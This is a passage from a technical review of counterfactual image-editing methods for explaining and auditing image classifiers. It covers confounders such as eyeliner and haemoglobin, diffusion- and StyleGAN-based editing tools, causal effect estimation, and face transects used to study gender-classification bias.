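One of the attributes for low haemoglobin made the eyeliner on the upper lid thicker and darker. This edit raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and also changed the predicted probability that the patient was female. Women have lower haemoglobin than men on average and are more likely to wear eyeliner, so eyeliner can help predict haemoglobin without affecting it.

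For example, suppose that 60 of every 100 patients are women, that 24 of these women wear eyeliner, and that no men do. Haemoglobin is low in 10% of the women and 4% of the men, regardless of eyeliner. The rate among eyeliner wearers is therefore 10%. The other 76 patients are 36 women and 40 men, of whom 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2 have low haemoglobin on average, a rate of 6.8%. Eyeliner therefore helps a classifier predict low haemoglobin, even though removing it would not change anyone's haemoglobin level.

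The panel thought that age might also contribute, but this link is less clear. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and Lang and Cole-Lewis note that haemoglobin is also lower in elderly people, so the direction of the effect would depend on which age groups wear the most eyeliner.

Training a classifier only on women would test whether sex explains the eyeliner effect. In the example, 10% of women have low haemoglobin whether or not they wear eyeliner, so this classifier should not respond to eyeliner. If it did, something other than sex would have to connect eyeliner with low haemoglobin. The panel proposed a similar check, splitting the data by sex, and asked whether the effect would persist with other eyeliner colours and in people with darker skin, since the coordinate specifically changed black eyeliner.

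### Which causal claim fails

Lang and colleagues state that their method "was not designed to assess causality" and that three core assumptions of causal inference do not hold. Applied to the question of whether eyeliner lowers haemoglobin, these are:

- Consistency: the haemoglobin we observe in people who wear eyeliner is what they would have if an experimenter had applied it, so "wearing eyeliner" must refer to a well-defined intervention.
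- Exchangeability: people who do and don't wear eyeliner would have the same haemoglobin on average if both groups wore it, or if neither did.
- Positivity: every kind of person in the study has some chance of wearing eyeliner and some chance of not wearing it.

In the example, exchangeability fails because the group with eyeliner contains only women, and positivity fails because no men wear eyeliner. Consistency is a bigger problem for eyelid pallor. Pallor could come from gland disease or makeup, and changing one might affect health differently from changing the other. Lang and colleagues add that a causal claim requires knowing that the cause came before the effect, and prediction models do not specifically account for this order.

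In their statement, the researchers withdraw any causal claim about disease, such as that eyeliner lowers haemoglobin or that pale eyelids result from high blood sugar. They can still claim that editing a photograph changes the classifier's output. They made the edits themselves and compared each photograph with its edited version, so differences between patients can't explain the change. The classifier can also score both versions of every photograph, whatever the patient's sex.

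The claim about eyeliner itself is less certain, because changing the coordinate may also have changed other features of the image. The paper describes its workflow as finding signals "correlated with" the classifier's predictions. That wording is more cautious than necessary for the edit as a whole, but reasonable for eyeliner.

Developers don't need to know what causes low haemoglobin to decide that a test for it shouldn't depend on makeup. To repair such classifiers, Lang and colleagues suggest removing makeup before taking photographs, changing which images the classifier trains on, or, for chest X-rays, training separate models for bedside and standing views.

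### Comparing groups without a classifier

If the aim is to learn how patients differ from healthy people, a classifier may not be needed to make the edits. In August 2026, He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, introduced a method that learns the difference from two sets of images. An encoder turns each image into a StyleGAN2 code w, and a second network splits this code into two parts:

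w ≈ c + s

The common part c describes what the two groups share, such as the anatomy of a healthy brain, and the salient part s describes what is specific to one group, such as a tumour. If x is a healthy scan and y is a scan with a tumour, the counterfactual for x is G(cₓ + s_y). Suppose x has the code (2, 0), with s = (0, 0), and y has the code (1, 3), with c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 3). Adding the tumour to x gives the code (2, 3), and removing it from y gives (1, 0).

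Many splits would add up to the right code, so the training includes two adversaries. One predicts from c which group the image belongs to, and the other predicts s from c. The network is trained to make both predictions fail. On brain scans, a separate classifier assigned 53.5% of the swapped images to the intended group when training used neither adversary, 63.8% with the first and 93.9% with both. A final step edits the generator's intermediate features to restore fine detail.

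He and Gori tested the method on three datasets. The table compares the complete method with the best result among three earlier contrastive analysis methods. The FID scores are for edits from the first group to the second, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Groups | Intended group | Best earlier | FID | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS2023, brain scans | Healthy, tumour | 91.4% | 90.1% | 25.2 | 98.6 |
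| BloodMNIST, white blood cells | Eosinophils, neutrophils | 98.1% | 81.9% | 43.4 | 149.5 |
| OCTMNIST, retinal cross-sections | Macular swelling, drusen (deposits) | 86.3% | 83.2% | 39.2 | 126.5 |

Only the brain scan comparison in this table is between patients and healthy people. The retinal comparison is between two diseases, each with its own signs, so the network needs a salient part for each. With only one salient part, the share of images assigned to the intended group fell to 68.9%.

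On the brain scans, He and Gori also compared their method with diffusion models guided by a classifier. Their method took 0.25 seconds per image, compared with 16 seconds or more for the guided methods, and had the best FID in both directions. When adding tumours, it changed the classifier's decision on 95.3% of images, slightly fewer than the 97.7% achieved by ACE, one of the guided methods, but ACE changed the pixels about a seventh as much. He and Gori note that the guided methods often add tumours that are too small or in the wrong place. Such edits fail to show what a tumour looks like, but a small misplaced spot that makes the classifier predict a tumour may explain the classifier better than a realistic tumour would.

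Contrastive analysis therefore explains the data rather than a model. It doesn't depend on the quirks of any one classifier, but confounders in the images can still affect it. If the group with low haemoglobin contained more women, eyeliner could end up in the salient part even if no classifier used it. Swapping the salient part also changes all of its features at once, so a classifier's response would not show which feature mattered.

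He and Gori acknowledge that their method does not enable causal discovery and is not identifiable without strong assumptions, so different splits into common and salient parts could fit the same images equally well. They suggest adding prior knowledge or images of the same patients over time to narrow the possibilities.

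## Counterfactual images from diffusion models and text prompts

StylEx and the method of He and Gori both use StyleGAN2 as their generator. StyleGAN2 needs separate training for each kind of picture, and StylEx also trains a new one for each classifier. StyleGAN2 works best when all the pictures have a similar layout, as portraits do, and works poorly on scenes such as streets, where the number and position of objects vary. Researchers have therefore turned to models already trained on a wide range of pictures. CLIP can translate a user's words into edits, and diffusion models can draw subjects for which no good StyleGAN exists.

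A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise ε mixed into an image x from the noisy image x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step number t rises. The trained model generates images by removing noise step by step, so it can edit an existing image by starting from a partly noised copy, which keeps most of the layout.

### Attributes that the user names

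Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, still use StyleGAN2, but CLIP replaces the training that StylEx repeats for each classifier. Their system, ZOOM, works as follows:

1. The user lists attributes, such as "bangs" (hair over the forehead) or "lipstick".
2. ZOOM converts each attribute into a StyleSpace direction Δs_i by StyleCLIP's method, for example from the difference between "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face".
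3. It generates one picture from a style code s and another from s + Σ w_i Δs_i / ‖Δs_i‖.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights w_i, within fixed limits, to mislead the target classifier.

The search minimises a loss with three terms:

L = α L_target + β L_struct + γ L_attr

L_target is low when the edit flips the classifier's prediction. L_struct penalises changes to the picture's overall structure, such as its contrast and background. L_attr penalises any change in CLIP's prediction of the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect. With an eyeglasses classifier, for example, this term stops ZOOM from simply adding or removing glasses.

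ZOOM therefore searches for edits that change the classifier's prediction but not CLIP's, and treats these as mistakes. This relies on CLIP to determine which changes should matter. If CLIP shares the classifier's bias, L_attr penalises the edits that would reveal it. Luo and colleagues assume that CLIP is unbiased, which is doubtful because CLIP associates "doctor" with men.

To compare attributes, ZOOM repeats the search with one attribute at a time and computes a sensitivity

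h_i = mean |f(x) − f(x̂_i)|

where x̂_i is the most misleading picture it found by changing attribute i. Suppose a change of hair length moves the probability of "young" from 0.9 to 0.4 on one face and from 0.2 to 0.3 on another. The sensitivity to hair length is then (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. A histogram shows the sensitivities for the whole list. Because of the absolute value, a bar doesn't show whether adding the attribute raises or lowers the score. An edit that disturbs the classifier in both directions also gets a high bar, whereas AttFind would discard it.

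A cat/dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, and making a cat's pupils more like a dog's moved the prediction towards "dog". An eyeglasses classifier responded most to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows and glasses are close together.

To check the histograms, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without, and only 100 of each opposite combination. As expected, "bangs" had the highest bar. They repeated the test with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes. Bangs again had the highest bar, but the other bars were lower. Luo and colleagues attribute this to AttGAN's better separation of attributes, which suggests that ZOOM's other bars are higher partly because its edits also change attributes they weren't meant to. They measured this spillover directly on 1,000 images and found that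 each edit mostly changed the intended attribute. However, they used CLIP both to find the edit directions and to measure the changes, so this check isn't independent.

ZOOM's results depend on which attributes the user lists. With five attributes (bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose), it flipped 62% of an age classifier's decisions. Adding "beard", "smiling" and "lipstick" raised this to 91%. A user who had stopped at five would have thought the classifier much more robust than it was. Luo and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the misleading images. It then withstood 97% of new ones made with a short search, up from 20%, and its accuracy on real photographs hardly changed (from 86.1% to 86.3%).

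*LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to propose edits and a diffusion model to make them, so it can edit photographs of ordinary scenes. The language model rewrites a caption of the photograph, for example by replacing "a dog on grass" with "a dog on snow". Null-text inversion then adjusts the embedding of an empty prompt until the diffusion model can reproduce the photograph, and the diffusion model regenerates the photograph to fit the new caption. The target classifier only has to label the results, so the method doesn't need access to its inner workings. The language model may suggest changes that a user would not have thought of, but it works from a caption, so it can easily miss details the caption omits, such as pupil size.

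### Searching first and naming afterwards

ZOOM can test only the features that someone names. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, remove this restriction by searching StyleSpace directly. Their system, UMO, starts with a random edit vector Δs, adds it to the codes of many pictures, and adjusts it to mislead the classifier. As in ZOOM, other terms in the loss preserve each picture's structure and CLIP's prediction, and a penalty on ‖Δs‖₁ keeps the edit small. When Wang and colleagues dropped the CLIP term while testing a gender classifier, the search changed the person's apparent gender.

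A classifier may have several weaknesses, so UMO trains several edit vectors at once. For each image, it finds the vector that misleads the classifier most and updates only that one, which encourages the vectors to specialise. UMO can run the same search in the h-space of a diffusion model.

UMO then uses CLIP to choose names for the changes from a list of candidate attributes proposed by GPT-4. It scores each attribute a by averaging Δh · Δt_a over the image pairs, where Δh is the difference between the CLIP embeddings of the edited and original images, and Δt_a is the difference between the text embeddings with and without a. To avoid a list of near-synonyms, UMO multiplies each score by a factor that is low for attributes similar to those it has already chosen.

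Wang and colleagues planted biases like those in the ZOOM experiment. UMO ranked the planted feature first for a gender classifier biased on smiling and an eyeglasses classifier biased on lipstick. For an age classifier biased on bangs, it ranked "brown hair" first and "bangs" second. The researchers noted that 86% of brown-haired faces in the original data were labelled "young", and concluded that UMO had found a second, unplanned bias. That is possible, but the 86% is weak evidence without the share of young faces among other hair colours. CLIP may also have mislabelled an edit that added brown bangs.

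Competing names can have similar scores. In a test on two pairs of pictures that differed mainly in lipstick, "lipstick" scored 0.127, "full lips" 0.111 and "lip gloss" 0.102. For a cat/dog classifier, the StyleGAN and diffusion versions produced the same top six of 88 candidates, including eye colour, vertical pupils and wearing a collar. This agreement supports the edits more than their names, because CLIP chose the names in both versions.

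### Letting the classifier guide the denoising

The classifier can also guide a diffusion model directly, without a text prompt. At each denoising step, the software computes the gradient of the classifier's score for the desired class, which gives the small change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. It then adds some of that change to the step. The final image should look realistic, and the classifier should assign it to the new class.

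One difficulty is that most classifiers have learned from clean pictures and give unreliable answers on noisy ones. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), gets round this by running an inner denoising loop at every step. It finishes the picture, computes the classifier's gradient on the clean result, and uses that gradient to correct the noisy version. With 60 steps, the inner loops alone take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the network. FastDiME saves most of this work by estimating the clean picture in one step:

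x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. According to Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, this makes the method about 20 times faster.

A bigger problem is that following the classifier's gradient usually produces an adversarial example. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose each affects the classifier's logit with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Changing every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight's sign moves the logit by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 2. That is enough to raise a probability from 27% to 73% with a change nobody would see.

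ACE, which the same three researchers presented in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), uses the diffusion model as a filter. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the procedure. ACE adds noise to the altered picture up to a moderate level τ and removes it again, an operation written F_τ. Faint patterns disappear under the noise, and the denoiser does not restore them because they don't look like parts of a natural picture. Large structures survive. ACE then searches for an alteration x′ that minimises

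L_class(F_τ(x′), y)

so that the classifier has to answer y after the filtering. An alteration that consists only of faint noise no longer works, and the search has to change something that the diffusion model will preserve, such as the shape of the mouth.

Another method, DVCE, filters the gradient instead of the picture. It uses a second classifier that is robust to adversarial changes, and when the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, it projects one onto a cone around the other. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) points out that the edit then follows mainly the robust classifier. A convincing edit may therefore explain the robust classifier instead of the one under study.

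*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model, where it works through named concepts. This helps developers willing to use the built-in classifier, but it does not explain one they already have.

If a classifier relies on faint patterns that people cannot see, any such filter will remove them and show only the other features the classifier uses. The resulting images are easier to understand, but they can make the classifier seem to rely on more sensible features than it does.

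### Limiting where the picture may change

Guidance can also change parts of the image that are irrelevant to the classifier's decision, and many recent methods use a mask to prevent this. Some fix the editable region at the start, but *FiRe* (2026) argues that this region may no longer fit as the image changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to recompute its masks during denoising.

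In October 2026, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, combined a moving mask with a faster kind of generator. CLEAR compresses the picture into a latent code z, mixes it with noise in the proportion 0.6z + 0.4ε, and follows a learned velocity v back to a clean code in 20 steps. The classifier supplies a second vector u, which points towards the desired class. The two often conflict, so CLEAR splits u into a part u∥ along the line of v and a part u⊥ at right angles to it. When u∥ points against v, CLEAR weakens it:

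û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥, with β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

For example, let v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine is −0.28, so β = 0.56 and û = (−0.12, 0.96). The component against the flow shrinks by more than half, and the perpendicular component stays the same. CLEAR then scales û so that the classifier's contribution is never longer than v.

The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that uses the classifier's gradients and internal activations. CLEAR keeps the top 5% of pixels for edits to smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, then selects the largest connected region and widens it slightly. It updates the region at every step and, at the end, restores the original pixels outside the final region.

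On 1,000 celebrity photographs, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of a smile classifier's decisions, with an FID of 2.18. MaskDiME flipped 99.4% with an FID of 2.51, and DiME flipped 97.0% with an FID of 18.1. CLEAR was also 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME. When Zeng and colleagues kept all of u∥, the FID rose to 4.47. When they removed all of it in cases of conflict, the flip rate fell to 95.6%. Copying the original pixels also improved realism, since the FID was 3.52 without it.

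Counterfactuals are still harder to produce for varied images. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, such as sorrel horses and zebras, DiME flipped none of the classifier's decisions and FastDiME flipped 14–20%, so replacing a GAN with a diffusion model is not enough on its own. CLEAR flipped at least 99.9%. But RCSB, which limits edits to fixed regions, had a better FID than CLEAR on all three pairs (8.0 against 24.3 for horses and zebras), which weakens the case against fixed regions.

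Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly preserving the image outside the region does not show that CLEAR chose the right region. If a smile classifier also responded to the lighting of the whole photograph, an edit limited to a small area around the mouth could not reveal it. The mask also does not separate the features within that area, so the lips, teeth and cheeks can all change together.

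### Directions in the embedding of a foundation model

Bender and Morik (2026) introduced the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE) in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* to try to change one feature of a picture at a time. A foundation model, which is a large, reusable pretrained model such as CLIP, computes an embedding z of the picture. The researchers train a diffusion model to turn embeddings back into pictures. As in unCLIP, a noise pattern x_T holds the details that the embedding leaves out.

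DiDAE adds a dictionary to unCLIP, a set of directions v_k that together describe any embedding through a coefficient c_k for each direction. If the images have attribute labels, orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, singular value decomposition finds the directions of greatest variation, much as principal component analysis does.

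The simplest edit is to reflect one component, replacing c_k by −c_k:

z′ = z − 2c_k v_k

Reflecting the embedding (3, 2) along v₁ = (1, 0) gives (−3, 2). Reflection suits a feature whose coefficients are spread evenly around zero. If the coefficients for glasses ran from 1 (none) to 5 (thick frames), reflecting a 4 would give −4, a value no real picture has.

To explain a particular classifier, Bender and Morik first fit a linear probe, a score w · z that imitates the classifier's output. They then move the embedding along one direction v until the score has exactly the opposite value:

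δ = −2(w · z)/(w · v) v

The new score is w · (z + δ) = w · z − 2(w · z) = −w · z, as intended. Take w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 2), which give a score of 4. For v = (1, 0), w · v = 2, so δ = (−4, 0). The new embedding is (−3, 2), and its score is −6 + 2 = −4. For v = (0, 1), δ = (0, −8), and the new embedding, (1, −6), also has a score of −4.

A weakness of the formula is that it works for every direction not exactly at right angles to w. If w is changed to (2, 0.01), the second coordinate barely affects the score. The score of z is now 2.02, and the step along (0, 1) is −2 × 2.02 / 0.01 = −404. The score still changes sign, but the embedding moves to (1, −402), far from anything the decoder has learned to draw. Flipping the probe therefore doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the feature, and the length of the step is more informative.

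In October, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replaced both edits. The new version records the smallest and largest value of each coefficient in a sample of real pictures and moves c_k to one of these limits, using the probe only to choose which one. It uses the step that would just reach the decision boundary, −(w · z)/(w · v) for a probe without a constant term, to test whether the edit goes far enough. If the second coordinate in the example ranges from −3 to 3, the original probe w = (2, 1) gives the edited embedding (1, −3) a score of −1, so the decision flips. With w = (2, 0.01), the score is still 1.97, and the method correctly reports no flip.

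The October version can also rank a whole dictionary of directions. It fits a sparse probe to select candidates, decodes the edits that should flip the decision into images, and runs the real classifier on them. A direction counts only if the classifier's decision changes and a check with the foundation model confirms that the intended coefficient moved the right way. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, the second-ranked direction was automatically labeled "tracks", but the images showed that it represented a central view down a receding railway line, often with no car.

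DiDAE is fast because it needs no gradients. In the October tests on faces, it made 14.3 pictures per second, compared with 0.02–0.03 for DiME, ACE and SCE, an earlier gradient-based method from the same group. These figures exclude the time to train the decoder, which is needed only once for each kind of picture. A separately trained classifier confirmed the flip in 58.9% of DiDAE's attempts, compared with 19.5% for DiME, 25.0% for ACE and 96.5% for SCE. Bender and colleagues suspect that some of SCE's success comes from unnatural textures that fool both classifiers. An ordinary diffusion autoencoder, which moves straight across the boundary, was about as fast as DiDAE and succeeded on 53.6% of attempts. But it changed hair colour, makeup and gender together, so the dictionary's main advantage is that it offers separate edits to compare.

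How separate they are depends on the dictionary. Bender and Morik write that reflection "isolates the causal effect" of a feature, which is too strong, since an edit along one direction can still change several visible properties even if that direction is perpendicular to the others. The October paper makes a weaker claim, treating confirmation by the foundation model as evidence only that the coefficient moved. It also reports that the "tracks" edits often rearranged the whole scene. The probe is also limited by what CLIP's embedding encodes. If the embedding barely encodes pupil size, the probe cannot reveal that the classifier uses it.

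### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Who or what chooses the feature | One feature at a time? | Access to the classifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOOM | The user | Yes, apart from spillover | Gradients | A StyleGAN for each domain, then a search for each picture |
| LANCE | A language model | One change of caption, though more may change in the picture | Predictions | Inversion and editing of each photograph |
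| UMO | A search, with names from CLIP | Not guaranteed | Gradients | A new search for each classifier |
| DiME, ACE | The classifier's gradient | No | Gradients | Roughly a minute per picture |
| CLEAR | The classifier's gradient, within a mask | No | Gradients and internal activations | About 1/58 of DiME's time |
| DiDAE | The dictionary, then the user or a ranking | One component, which may combine features | Outputs, to fit the probe | A decoder and dictionary for each domain, then about 14 faces per second |

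A researcher who suspects that a classifier uses a particular feature can start with ZOOM or LANCE. A researcher with no particular feature in mind can use UMO or DiDAE's ranking to find candidate features, and guided diffusion to find a change that is enough to alter the decision. If the classifier is available only through an online service that returns predictions, LANCE and DiDAE are the only options among these methods.

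## What an edit shows about the features a classifier uses

A researcher can run a classifier f on an image x and its edited version x′ and measure the difference f(x′) − f(x) directly. The uncertainty is about which features the edit changed, since it may alter hair, lighting and apparent age along with the intended feature. In a drug trial, researchers know what the treatment is, but they can't observe the same patient at the same moment with and without it.

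### The average effect of a feature

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a feature, which they call a concept, as an average over images:

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and g is the process that produces the images. The expression do(C = 1) means adding the concept while leaving all the others alone. Without it, the formula becomes a plain comparison between images that happen to contain the concept and images that don't:

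E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

Suppose photographs of bicycles often contain cars. The plain comparison will show higher "bicycle" scores for photographs with cars. But if erasing the cars leaves the scores unchanged, the CaCE of cars is zero, and the classifier does not rely on them. The effect also depends on g. A car pasted onto a picture of a street may lack a shadow, so it may affect the score differently from a car that was in the original picture.

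Goyal and colleagues first tested the idea on drawings of a single bar. A classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. They measured the colour's true effect on the classifier by redrawing every bar in the other colour. They then tried to estimate this effect with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a code and decodes the code back into an image. Dec-CaCE decodes the same code once in each colour and compares the two pictures. EncDec-CaCE encodes an existing image, decodes it in the opposite colour, and compares the result with the original. The table also includes TCAV, an earlier method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activations.

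| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour, but the plain comparison still gave 0.21. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier of orientation would produce a difference of 0.2.

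Dec-CaCE also came within about 0.06 of the true effect when the researchers pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. This test was easy for a generator because the pasted object always had the same size and position. For blonde hair in celebrity photographs, the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues compared Dec-CaCE's estimate with one based on edits from another generator, StarGAN. The estimates agreed well, but two generators trained on similar photographs could make the same unwanted changes.

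They also propose two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. The first edits the class itself, such as turning a 3 into a 7, which should change a digit classifier's output a lot. The average effect was 0.152, against an expected maximum of about 0.2. The second edits a dummy concept unrelated to the classes, and its effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero. A method that fails either check is probably wrong, but one that passes both may still give the wrong effect for the concept of interest. *CEBaB* (2022), which made a similar comparison for language models, found that most of the methods it tested could not beat a simple baseline.

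### One edit, two changed features

Suppose a classifier's score is 3 × makeup, and gender has no effect on it. To test for gender bias, a researcher edits some faces along a gender direction. The edit changes apparent gender by 1 unit but also adds 0.8 units of makeup, so the score rises by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the researcher assumes the edit changed only gender, they will wrongly attribute the whole rise to gender.

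A second edit can correct the mistake. Let a makeup edit add 1 unit of makeup and change gender by 0.1, which raises the score by 3.0. If w_g and w_m are the unknown weights of gender and makeup, the two edits give two equations:

w_g + 0.8 w_m = 2.4

0.1 w_g + w_m = 3.0

The first equation gives w_g = 2.4 − 0.8 w_m. Substituting this into the second gives 0.24 + 0.92 w_m = 3.0, so w_m = 3 and w_g = 0. Each edit changed both features, but together they recover the right weights because the researcher knew the size of each change. Errors in measuring those changes would lead to errors in the weights. If annotators had rated the makeup change in the gender edit as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the calculated weight for gender would have been 0.32 instead of 0.

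The method fails if the edits also change an unmeasured feature. Suppose the true score is 3 × makeup + 2 × hair length, and each edit lengthens the hair by half as much as it changes gender, which is 0.5 units for the gender edit and 0.05 for the makeup edit. The score now rises by 3.4 for the gender edit and 3.1 for the makeup edit. Solving the equations with these values gives w_m = 3 and w_g = 1, which wrongly attributes the effect of hair length to gender.

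Repeating the two edits on a million faces would give the same wrong answer. Measuring hair length would not be enough either if every available edit changed hair and gender in the same proportion, because such edits cannot separate the two weights. The researcher would need an edit that changes them in a different proportion, such as one that lengthens the hair without changing gender.

### A smile detector

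Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, ran into this problem with a classifier trained to detect smiles in celebrity photographs. It was 89.3% accurate on real images. For each attribute, such as heavy makeup or youth, they found a direction d much as in InterFaceGAN, using the latent codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without. They balanced the two groups for smiling, so that the direction would not include a smile. They then measured the average change in the classifier's score:

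S(d) = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

The classifier's score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the step, and it changed most on faces the classifier was unsure about. Changing apparent age, hair colour, stubble or makeup flipped some decisions, even though the mouth looked nearly the same to the researchers before and after the edit.

Denton and colleagues write that a large S could mean the classifier responds to the attribute or to some other difference between the two pictures. The second explanation is plausible because their makeup direction often changed the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard. Results on real photographs don't show which explanation is right. The classifier wrongly detected a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without it, but the rates for women and men also differed, at 16.5% and 11.9%. The higher rate with makeup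 could be due to the makeup or to anything else that tends to distinguish photographs of women from photographs of men.

The researchers suggest asking people what else they see changing in each pair of pictures, but they relied on their own inspection and left the larger study for later. They decided not to edit gender because their dataset records it as a binary that is visible in the face, and an edit based on those labels would change a set of correlated features that people read as signs of gender. They advise editing only observable characteristics, such as a beard. This is also good advice for causal inference, since it is unclear what would remain of a "gender" edit after removing its effects on hair, makeup and face shape.

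*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) argues that this method makes it difficult to change one specific attribute because its latent codes do not correspond directly to attributes. The objection is fair, but the makeup example shows that an imperfect edit can still be informative if someone measures what it changed.

### Face transects

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues made those measurements in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They wanted to explain a well-known result about software that classifies gender from faces. MIT News reported that three commercial systems had misclassified 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a collection of portraits of members of parliament in Scandinavia and Africa.

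These figures show who was misclassified, but not which feature caused the errors. In PPB, almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women wrong and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, it will misclassify 17% of the dark-skinned women and 6.5% of the light-skinned women, although skin colour has no effect.

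To separate such features, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated transects, which are grids of faces that share a starting point and change one attribute along each axis. Theirs had eight faces each, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. They made and analysed them as follows:

1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2. Five people rated each face for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, makeup, facial hair, smiling and how fake it looked.
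2. They fitted a linear model for each attribute, which gave a direction in latent space. Shen and colleagues had used a trained predictor for the labels, but Balakrishnan and colleagues preferred human ratings because a predictor's own biases would affect the directions.
3. They made each direction perpendicular to the boundaries' normals for the other attributes. Before this step, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine, and afterwards this was much less apparent.
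4. They moved each random starting point to a position where the models gave neutral values for skin colour, hair length and gender, then stepped to the eight corners of the grid. They made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 faces.
5. Annotators rated these faces too, and the analysis used their ratings instead of the values the researchers had intended. In one transect, people saw a man where the settings called for a woman.

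Balakrishnan and colleagues collected 520,000 ratings over the two rounds in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. They then removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous and faces of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

Since some edits still changed more than one attribute, they also adjusted for the ratings. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability p of a classification error:

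log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j

Each of the 17 variables x_j is 1 if a face has a particular attribute, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient of 0.7 would double the odds of an error, which raises an error rate of 10% to about 18%. The regression serves the same purpose as the two equations in the makeup example, but uses thousands of faces.

Balakrishnan and colleagues say that for a coefficient to count as a causal effect, the model's form must fit the data reasonably well, and the model must include every relevant attribute but leave out any that the feature itself influences. For example, adjusting for makeup removes whatever part of the gender effect comes through makeup. Whether that adjustment is right depends on whether "gender" in the question includes makeup, and a regression can't determine this.

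They tested two classifiers of their own, trained on different collections of faces. On PPB, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the transects, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all had significant effects in the regression, but the effect of skin colour was negligible. The PPB results therefore suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the transect results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, as well as more children and teenagers.

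An earlier experiment partly supports this. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed the skin colour in existing images and also concluded that it did not cause the accuracy gap. But they ruled out hair length too, because the gap remained when faces were cropped to exclude the hair, and they found that lip and eye makeup strongly predicted a "female" classification. The two results on hair are compatible, because a classifier may still use hair when it is visible, even if hair does not explain the gap.

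### How far the transects can be trusted

One objection is that small flaws in a generated face can affect a classifier even if people overlook them. Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that they removed the worst images and that raters judged a face fake or likely fake in fewer than 10% of ratings. The broad pattern of errors was also similar on PPB and the transects, with more errors on women. These findings make it less likely that image flaws caused the main results, but they don't rule out flaws that accompany one particular attribute.

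The correct answers also come from annotators, since a generated face has no gender or age apart from how people see it. The annotators agreed well, with a typical spread of about a tenth of each scale. Balakrishnan and colleagues also point out that such classifiers learn to predict a casual observer's impression. But annotators who agree can share a bias. If they judge gender partly by hair, the "correct" answer changes when the hair does, and some of the classifier's reliance on hair will not count as an error.

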